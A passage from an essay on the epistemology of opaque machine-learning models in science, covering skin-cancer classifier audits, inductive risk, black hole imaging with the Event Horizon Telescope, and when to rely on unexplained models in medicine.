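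No amount of looking inside a network will reveal a mechanism that its data leave open. McCormick (2026), in *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, argues that many incompatible mechanisms typically fit the same observations, so accurate predictions are not enough to show that a model has found the right one. This is easy to see with a single protein and a single disease. Suppose half the population has the protein in their blood. Of those who have it, 80 per cent are ill, and of those who don't, 20 per cent are. At least three mechanisms could produce exactly these figures:

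| Mechanism | Ill, among people with the protein | Ill, if a drug removes the protein from everyone | Have the protein, if a vaccine prevents the disease in everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The protein causes the disease | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| The disease produces the protein | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| An unrecorded gene causes both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

(For the gene, assume that half the population has it, and that the protein and the disease each match it independently in about 89 per cent of people.)

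A network trained on blood tests and diagnoses would learn the 80 and 20 per cent in all three cases. An engineer could identify every component and confirm each match by intervention, and still not know whether the drug would work. Only the experiments in the last two columns can settle that. They provide the kind of information about causes, mechanisms and laws that Facchini and Termine asked for.

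### What skin-cancer classifiers respond to

The melanoma classifier is Sullivan's best case, because doctors had so much evidence about moles before anyone built it. But that evidence supports the classifier only if it uses the same features as the doctors. Buijsman and Durán point out that Sullivan does not explain how to identify the correlations the classifier uses, or what to do if they are too complicated to follow.

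DeGrave, Cai and colleagues later investigated this for five skin-cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. One, DeepDerm, reproduces the classifier that Sullivan discusses and was trained on the original data. Two others were smartphone apps.

For each classifier, the team trained a second network to alter photographs of skin. This network turned each photograph into two realistic versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. For thousands of images, two dermatologists independently compared the versions without knowing which was which and wrote down every difference they noticed. The classifier probably used the differences that kept recurring.

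The most common difference was the darkness of the mole. Four of the classifiers treated darker moles as more likely to be melanomas, as dermatologists do, and the fifth did so except on a type of image it had never trained on. DeepDerm and both apps also used irregular networks of pigment, another sign that dermatologists look for. These findings support Sullivan, but the classifiers also responded to the skin around the mole, including its texture, hair and how pink it looked.

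The team tested the effect of pinkness by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards "benign" by as much as 0.17, and moved the output of Scanoma, one of the apps, towards "malignant". Since the shift resembled a change of lighting or camera settings, both effects are almost certainly undesirable. Other cases are less clear. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can be a sign of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, and hair may indicate where on the body the mole is. Darker surrounding skin also pushed the classifiers towards "malignant", but the team could not tell whether the classifiers were responding to skin colour or to shadow.

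None of the five models did well on the only set of images known to be new to all of them, which came from Stanford's clinics and included a wider range of skin colours and some rare diseases. This set had only 282 images after the team narrowed it down to melanomas and similar-looking moles. The colour of the lighting may not be the only cause of the poor results.

I think the audit undermines Sullivan's use of the melanoma case. DeepDerm used both the look of a mole and the colour balance of the photograph, and medical research connects only the first with cancer. Before the audit, a doctor who cited that research in the classifier's favour couldn't have known how much of its output the research supported. Saliency maps wouldn't have helped her much either, because they show where in an image a classifier is sensitive, and a pink tint covers the whole image.

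The audit fits better with her broader claim that scientists can do without the details of implementation. Nobody had to interpret any weights. Making the paired images did require access to the full models, which some developers refused to provide, but anyone who can submit photographs to a classifier can repeat the colour test. Scientists can't judge the link strong without knowing what the output depends on, but experiments on the inputs can often reveal enough about that.

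Background knowledge can sometimes do part of the work. Buijsman and Durán describe an argument by Knüsel and Baumberger about whether human activity caused the rise in global temperature. Physicists can answer this with an energy-balance model, a single equation that in its simplest form is

C · dT/dt = F − λT

T is the change in temperature, F is the extra heating, C is the heat needed to warm the climate by one degree, and λ measures how quickly a warmer planet loses heat. The equation reproduces the warming if F includes human influences, and without them the temperature stays roughly level. A machine-learning model gave the same pattern, and Knüsel and Baumberger argue that this agreement with known physics lets scientists use the machine-learning model in explanations as well. Buijsman and Durán are not sure that the link between that model and the climate could be made strong enough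 without the equation. If it couldn't, the machine-learning model adds little, because scientists who have the equation already have the explanation.

### How much evidence is enough

Whatever evidence a scientist collects, she may still be wrong to accept that a model explains something. Philosophers call this inductive risk, and many of them think that the consequences of a mistake should influence how much evidence people demand. A simple calculation gives the idea. If accepting a true claim brings a benefit b and accepting a false one does harm h, then accepting it is worthwhile only when its probability p satisfies

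p > h / (b + h)

If the harm equals the benefit, p has to exceed 0.5. If the harm is nine times as large, p has to exceed 0.9.

Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* applies this kind of reasoning to neural networks, though without the formula. Higher stakes call for more outside evidence connecting a network to its target, and for better evidence about what the network itself relies on. The second requirement goes further than her original argument and brings her closer to Räz and Beisbart.

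She again uses the facial-image model as her example. Theories that character can be read from faces have long been used to justify racism and eugenics, and gay people face discrimination in much of the world, so accepting such a theory by mistake could do great harm. Using saliency maps, the researchers found that the network placed a lot of weight on make-up and hairstyle. A network that recognizes handwritten digits would not need such careful checking.

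A scientist can report how probable a conclusion is and leave others to decide what to do about it, but some decisions have to be made before there is any result to report. Sullivan discusses, for example, a study of racial bias in American police stops, in which the records gave each driver's race as the officer had perceived it. The researchers suggested that a third party could judge it from the driver's licence photograph instead. The two methods could lead to different conclusions about bias, and Sullivan argues that choosing between them involves social and political values as well as accuracy.

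Like the stakes, what counts as an acceptable reason for a decision depends on the people involved. Sullivan compares COMPAS, a real risk score that American courts have used in sentencing and parole decisions, with an imaginary model that predicts cancer. Both are opaque, and in her example both use a person's postcode. The postcode helps to predict cancer because the area has a polluted industrial site, and it helps to predict reoffending because of how the police work there. A patient could reasonably accept her postcode as the reason her doctor offers extra screening, but a prisoner could reasonably reject it as a reason for refusing parole, because it reflects what other people in the area do rather than anything the prisoner has done.

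### From a question to a study

The debate suggests a way to proceed for a scientist who has a trained network and wants to explain something with it:

1. State the question. "Which patients will fall ill?" and "Why do they fall ill?" need different evidence, even if the same network prompted both.
2. State what the network would have to track for its output to help answer that question, and test whether it does, by changing its inputs or its components.
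3. List the evidence from outside the network that this feature is connected to the phenomenon in the required way. Evidence about a neighbouring feature doesn't count, as the colour of the skin photographs showed.
4. Choose the study that would supply what is missing, and set the standard of proof according to the harm that a mistake would do.

For Deep Patient, the answers depend heavily on the question:

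| Question | What the network would have to track | Evidence so far | Study to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one network predict many diseases from past records? | Any pattern that persists in later records | The test on 76,214 patients | The same test at another hospital |
| Who will develop diabetes? | Signs of the disease, not of a doctor's decision to test | Known risk factors, but poor results on uncomplicated cases | Testing a random sample of patients for diabetes |
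| Why do people with certain records develop schizophrenia? | A cause of the disease, not an early symptom | None from the network itself | Following people from before their first symptoms |

The second question shows why the choice of study matters. Sullivan lists further statistical models, clinical trials and long-term studies as ways to reduce Deep Patient's link uncertainty. Further models of the same records would help if the worry were that one network had found a fluke. They would not help with diabetes, because the diagnoses in those records depend on who was tested. Suppose diabetes is equally common in two groups of patients, but doctors test one group more often:

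| | Patients | Have diabetes | Have a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often tested | 1,000 | 100 | 90 |
| Rarely tested | 1,000 | 100 | 30 |

In the records, 9 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second have diabetes. Any accurate model of these records will associate frequent testing with three times the risk, and ten such models will agree. If the hospital tests a random sample from each group, it will find diabetes in about 10 per cent of each, and the apparent effect of testing will disappear. It can then check which of the network's other predictions match the new diagnoses.

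This would show what the network tracks, but not what causes diabetes. The third question, about schizophrenia, also requires evidence about causes. An engineer might find that the network relies on earlier prescriptions for sleeping pills. The possibilities are the same three as with the protein: poor sleep might contribute to the illness, it might be an early symptom, or stress might cause both. A study that followed people for years, starting before they had any symptoms, could show whether the poor sleep came first, but it couldn't rule out unmeasured stress as the cause of both. To do that, researchers would have to improve the sleep of a randomly chosen half of the participants and compare how many in each half became ill.

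A laboratory looking for its next project doesn't need to wait for that trial. It could reasonably pursue the idea even if the idea had only a one in ten chance of being right, because it would lose some time and money if the study failed. A psychiatrist would need much stronger evidence before telling healthy people that their insomnia could lead to schizophrenia.

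## Deciding whether to rely on a model that stays opaque

A radiologist with forty scans to read today has to decide now whether to use the scan program, whereas a psychiatrist can wait years for a trial before warning anyone about insomnia. The radiologist doesn't know what data the program was trained on, and nobody has matched its components to anything in a lung. The program's record of right and wrong answers may be the only evidence she has.

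### Trust without insight

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that evidence of this sort can be enough. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a person may believe a computer's result if it came from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if she can't follow the steps. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow likely if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made today's cup by luck.

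They had computer simulations in mind, and they list four sources of reliability:

- Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations its authors wrote down, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- In robustness analysis, researchers build models with different structures and look for results that all of them share.
- Techniques have a history of successes and failures in earlier projects.
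- Experts can judge the assumptions and the results, although this is weak evidence by itself.

One example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One followed individual people through a realistic network of contacts, and the other treated the population as groups linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. In the second, 5 to 10 per cent more of the population fell ill, which the modellers attributed to the assumption that people within a group mix evenly. The agreement is a reason to trust both simulations on the timing of the peak, but not on the size of the epidemic.

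Verification doesn't carry over well to the scan program. An engineer can check that the software multiplies and adds correctly, but nobody specified what the weights should compute. *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* (Grünke, 2022) similarly argues that opacity is no obstacle in principle to learning from simulations but could be a fundamental one for machine learning.

Durán and Formanek also want reasons for trusting each source. A vendor's validation study supports relying on the program only if the study was sound, and judging that takes further evidence. They admit they cannot say where this chain of evidence ends.

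### Where a good record ends

A method's record of success applies only to conditions like those in which people tested it. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a method that has worked well in one field may be unreliable in a completely different one.

Suppose the program has made no mistakes on 1,000 scans with known diagnoses. If its true error rate were e, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that is still plausible:

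e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 scans, that limit is 0.3 per cent. But if only 20 of the scans came from patients who had already had a lung operation, the limit for those patients is 14 per cent. The test gives no limit for kinds of patient it did not include.

The radiologist can list the patients in her test but not those in the training set, so she doesn't know which groups to test separately. A chemist using AlphaFold 3 is better off because she can compare a new ligand with the public training structures.

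Sometimes nobody can test the conditions that matter. Durán and Formanek mention climate science, where data are so scarce that trust depends largely on experts. Astronomers who study black holes also have little data, and they can't intervene on the objects they study.

### Turning sparse data into an image

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) examines the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that work together as one. The telescope's first images show the black hole in the galaxy M87 and Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy.

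Each pair of telescopes measures how strongly the source's brightness varies in stripes of one width and direction. The further apart the telescopes, the narrower the stripes. If I(x, y) is the brightness at each point of the sky, the measurement is

V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

where u and v give the separation of the pair in wavelengths. With V for every u and v, a computer could recover the image exactly. But eight telescopes make only 28 pairs, and although the Earth's rotation turns each pair through a range of directions, most values remain unmeasured.

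A row of four pixels, a, b, c and d, shows why this is a problem. Suppose the telescopes measure only the total, a + b + c + d = 4, and the alternating sum, a − b + c − d = 0. Three very different images fit:

| Image | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slice through a ring | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A bright blob | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| An even glow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An algorithm that favors smooth images would select the even glow, whatever was really there. Every imaging algorithm needs some bias like this, so the main feature of an image made with only one algorithm could come from the algorithm itself.

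The astronomers therefore compared several imaging methods. An old method called CLEAN builds up an image from points of light. Others produce an image that fits the data and is also smooth or compact. For Sagittarius A*, the team added a method that samples many possible images according to their probability. The team then sorted the images from all the methods into four clusters, three of which showed a ring. The bright spots on the ring moved when the method changed, so the team did not trust their positions.

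None of these methods used simulations of gas around a black hole, so errors in the simulations can't have produced the ring. But the methods all used the same telescope data, so a fault in those data could have made all their results wrong.

### Eleven tests for the simulations

Astronomers do need simulations to interpret the image, for instance to estimate how fast the black hole spins. The simulations treat the hot gas, or plasma, as a magnetised fluid moving through the curved space around the black hole. A second program then traces the light to predict what telescopes would record. The models differ in the black hole's spin, magnetic field strength, viewing angle and electron temperature. The standard models set the electron temperature with a simple formula.

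The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration (2023), in *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. V*, compared such models with eleven observational constraints. Five came from the telescope's own data, such as the ring's diameter and width. Four came from other observations, including X-rays and infrared light. The last two concerned variability, or how much the source changes over time. The team ran the standard models in three separately written codes. These are the shares that passed some of the tests:

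| Constraint | KHARMA | BHAC | H-AMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the source | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Width of the ring | 35% | 21% | 29% |
| Size at a longer wavelength | 65% | 59% | 46% |
| X-ray brightness | 46% | 70% | 61% |
| Variability of total brightness | 20% | 27% | 7% |

The measure in the last row is the standard deviation of the brightness over three hours, divided by its average:

M₃ = σ/μ

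An M₃ of 0.05 means that the brightness typically differs from its average by 5 per cent. Most models varied more than the real source.

No standard model passed all eleven tests. Doboszewski and Elder report that two models passed, in every code, the nine tests that don't involve variability. The collaboration also tried modified models, and six of these, all with different assumptions about the electrons' energies, initially passed all eleven tests. But those simulations covered only about 28 hours of the source's behaviour, or roughly nine three-hour stretches, which made them a weaker test than longer runs. When the team extended the runs to about 85 hours, each of the six models failed at least one test, usually by varying too much.

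Two neighbouring standard models had failed only because the source looked too small from one angle and too large from the other, so the team tried another model with an angle in between. It passed every test computed for it, but the team still considered it unpromising, partly because similar models failed in the other codes. It also produced light with a polarisation of about 1 per cent, whereas the real figure is around 7 per cent. Polarisation was not among the eleven constraints, so a model chosen for passing them could still be badly wrong about something they did not test.

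### Inaccurate or opaque?

A model can be wrong without being opaque. An engineer whose bridge calculation fails because it leaves out the wind knows what is wrong with it. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers lack this knowledge about their models of Sagittarius A*. The models may be missing some physics, but someone may also have measured or applied a constraint incorrectly, or the simulations may predict one badly for numerical reasons.

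For example, the telescopes may be picking up a steady glow from a larger region. Suppose the source near the black hole has an average brightness of 2 units and a standard deviation of 0.2, so M₃ is 0.1. A constant glow of 0.5 units would raise the average to 2.5 and lower M₃ to 0.08. The models would then seem too variable even if they were right. Observations at longer wavelengths make such a glow unlikely, though the collaboration did not rule it out.

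Astronomers also can't easily test the simulations and the source separately, because they judge the simulations by the source's properties but infer some of those properties from the simulations. Doboszewski and Elder compare this with the philosopher Eric Winsberg's point that climate modelers do not always know which features of a model account for its successes and failures. A climate model may reproduce past rainfall because it represents clouds well or because two errors cancel out, and modelers have reason to expect it to work in a warmer climate only in the first case. For M87's black hole, by contrast, astronomers can point to a class of models that reproduces what they observe.

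The people who built the simulations know what each part is supposed to represent, but not which parts represent the source well enough. This isn't link opacity in the strict sense, but it still counts as opacity by Humphreys's definition, since the assumption that causes a failure is surely a relevant element of the process.

Albentosa-Ruiz, Washington and colleagues (2026), in *Full-polarization millimeter wavelength variability of Sagittarius A\*, during the 2018 EHT campaign*, added nine measurements of M₃ from 2018 to the five from 2017. All were low except one value of about 0.1 after an X-ray flare, so a bad week of observations in 2017 is no longer a likely explanation. Simulations that calculate the electrons' temperature separately came closer to the real source, and closer still when the electrons could cool by radiating. *Electromagnetic Observables of Weakly Collisional Black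 Hole Accretion* (2025) reports that adding dissipative effects, which the usual fluid models leave out, also reduced variability and hardly changed the average images.

The missing-physics explanation is therefore more plausible than in the original analysis. But several changes now reduce variability, so a model may match the observed value for the wrong reason.

### Networks trained on simulations

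In *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope III*, Janssen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on synthetic observations made from such simulations, then applied the networks to the real data. For Sagittarius A*, this gave an estimated spin of about 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 is the maximum.

There is almost no input opacity here, because the team generated every training example and knows the spin behind each one. The main difficulty is whether the simulations resemble Sagittarius A* closely enough, and knowing the data completely doesn't help with that. If the simulations misrepresent how its gas behaves, a network can learn them perfectly and still be wrong about the black hole.

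Tests on held-out simulations can't reveal this kind of error, because those simulations share the same flaw. *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope II* (2025) warns that low errors on synthetic data are easy to achieve, especially when the simulated observations are too simple. In the third paper, the error on held-out simulations of Sagittarius A* was about 10 per cent. The networks gave wider ranges of answers for the real data, which Janssen and colleagues attribute to missing physics, gaps in the library of simulations, or both. The wider ranges are a useful warning, but they can't fully allow for physics missing from the whole library.

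The team found that its network used changes in polarisation over time to work out the spin and the viewing angle. This is a more specific reason for caution, because the simulations have done worst at reproducing how the source varies. The known mismatch is in changes in total brightness, so the simulations may still get polarisation right. Two equally good networks, which differed only in how long they had trained, also disagreed about which way the gas rotates as seen from Earth.

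Training a model on one set of simulations and testing it on another can expose some of the flaws it inherits from its training data. Doboszewski and Elder describe a network that used a single galaxy to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contains, to within 10 per cent. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues had about a million simulated galaxies to work with, but a network trained on galaxies from one simulation project, IllustrisTNG, failed on those from another, SIMBA, and vice versa. Success on both would have been encouraging but not conclusive, because two simulations can share a mistake.

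### PRIMO

Simulations can also shape the image itself. *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* (2022) describes a method that learns what black holes look like from simulated images. It finds a set of basic patterns E₁, E₂ and so on, called principal components, and builds every image as a weighted sum of them:

image = c₁E₁ + c₂E₂ + … + c_K E_K

The algorithm chooses the weights c that best fit the telescope data. Each pattern covers the whole image, so the weights also fill in everything the telescopes did not measure.

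In the four-pixel example, suppose every simulated image is a ring of the form (r, 0, 0, r). A measured total of 4 then gives r = 2, and the algorithm returns a complete ring even if the source is a blob.

PRIMO's real library is far more varied, with 30,720 simulated snapshots, and its patterns can combine into shapes that the library lacks. In tests, PRIMO accurately reconstructed simulated images whose settings differed a lot from those in its library. Doboszewski and Elder add that it worked when researchers trained it on random structures instead of black holes, although it then needed more patterns. These tests make it unlikely that PRIMO can only produce a ring.

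*The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* (2023) applied the method to the 2017 data and produced an image about twice as sharp as the original. Some of its detail is finer than the telescopes could resolve and comes from the simulations, where particular fine structures tend to accompany particular coarse ones. The team also published a version blurred to the telescopes' resolution, which is safer to rely on.

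PRIMO's calculations are fairly easy to follow, unlike those of a deep network. Its main weakness comes from the simulations in its library, so replacing it with a more readable algorithm trained on the same library would not help. This weakness matters less for M87, where some simulations fit the observations, than it would for Sagittarius A*.

### Conditions for trusting an opaque method

Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions:

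1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They first test the method in a domain that scientists have already explored by other means.
4. The results agree with those of independent methods.

The first three are enough for repeated observations of a familiar source. The fourth is also necessary when the method goes beyond what scientists have explored. PRIMO's extra detail fails the fourth because no other method can confirm it. PRIMO's agreement with the earlier image is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both images use the same data and PRIMO's developers scaled the simulations to a black hole mass that came partly from the earlier image.

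A search for asteroids illustrates these conditions. Volunteers marked asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images, and an opaque network learned from their marks. The network then found 2,487 possible new trails in the archive, and astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them (68 per cent). The network was not especially reliable by itself, but the astronomers' check made the results reliable. That check covered only trails the network had found, so it does not show how many the network missed.

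Because the radiologist doesn't know what the model was trained on, she can't apply the first condition, and the second is hard to meet. Doboszewski and Elder can set interpretability aside partly because astronomers usually know exactly what they trained their networks on. The radiologist has to put much more weight on tests against known diagnoses and on independent methods.

### When to choose an interpretable model

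The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should often avoid black boxes and build models that are readable from the start. As Doboszewski and Elder summarise the argument, explaining a black box afterwards usually means building a second model that gives similar answers. The second model shows only how the first might work. Journalists at ProPublica used such a model to argue that COMPAS, a risk score used by courts, was biased against black people. Their model reproduced the scores and was biased, but that didn't prove COMPAS reached them the same way.

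Rudin also argues that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, though building a good one takes more work and more knowledge of the subject. Physicists disagree about this. Some at the Large Hadron Collider expect a trade-off with neural networks, while one astronomy study found that machine-learning models produced catalogues about as good as those from older methods.

Doboszewski and Elder reply that astronomers have little need for readable models where independent checks exist. A mistake about a black hole is unlikely to hurt anyone, and nobody has a right to an explanation of it. They agree with Rudin about courts, where a defendant may be entitled to know the reasons for a decision.

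Their reply is convincing for astronomy, but it depends on the checks. Readability helps most when the available checks share the model's blind spots, as with the pneumonia records, where the mistake about asthma was visible only in the readable model. Readability wouldn't have solved the problem with Sagittarius A*, because astronomers can already read the equations in their simulations.

### Making the decision

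The radiologist should start by listing the checks that don't depend on the program. Biopsies are the best, because they use neither the vendor's data nor its assumptions. A second program from another vendor is cheaper, but it may have learned from the same public scans.

She can measure how much that matters. Suppose each program gives the wrong verdict on 100 of 1,000 scans with known diagnoses. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 10 scans. They would agree on about 820, and only 1.2 per cent of those shared verdicts would be wrong. If they are both wrong on 60 scans instead, they agree on 920, and 6.5 per cent of the shared verdicts are wrong. Agreement then adds little to each program's 90 per cent accuracy. Some overlap in mistakes is normal because some scans are hard for everyone, but a large overlap suggests shared data or a shared shortcut.

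The value of a check also depends on what an error would cost. Let e be the share of scans on which the program makes a serious error, h the harm of one such error, and q the share of these errors that the check catches. A check that costs c per scan is worthwhile if

q · e · h > c

Suppose the program's error rate, e, is 1 per cent and a missed tumour is 1,000 times as bad as the cost of one check. A check that catches 80 per cent of the errors prevents harm equal to eight times its cost. If the check shares the program's weaknesses and catches only 5 per cent, it prevents harm equal to half its cost, so it isn't worth having.

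A model that is reliable on average can still make errors that nobody should accept. Humphreys has objected to reliabilism for this reason. A program that identifies suspects by their faces might nearly always be right, but one false identification could be serious enough to justify no longer trusting it. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* makes the related point that users can't simply assume a system is correct when a mistake could have moral and legal consequences.

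Applied to the cases so far, these considerations lead to quite different decisions:

| Use | Independent check | What the check shares with the model | Cost of an error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding asteroid trails | Astronomers inspect each one | The pictures | Wasted time | Rely on the network to find candidates |
| Imaging M87's black hole again | Other imaging algorithms | The telescope data | A false scientific claim | Rely on features that all the methods find |
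| Inferring the spin of Sagittarius A* | Other fits to simulations | The simulated physics | A false claim that others build on | Treat the result as a hypothesis |
| Giving a second opinion on scans | The radiologist, then biopsies | Probably little | A needless biopsy, or a missed tumour | Use it after she has read the scan |
| Deciding on parole | Later arrests, but only of people released | Police practice | Unjust imprisonment | Use a readable model, or none |

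In the fourth row, it matters whether the radiologist or the program reads the scans first. If she reads each scan before running the program, it can point out a tumour she overlooked, and its own misses do little harm as long as she reads as carefully as before. If the hospital uses the program to choose which scans she reads, nobody looks at the ones it wrongly passes as healthy. To use it that way, the hospital would need much stronger evidence, including biopsies or follow-up for a random sample of the patients the program passed.

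She should also decide in advance what would make her stop relying on the program. A new scanner, a new group of patients or a vendor update could each take it outside the conditions she tested, and she would then have to test it again before relying on it.
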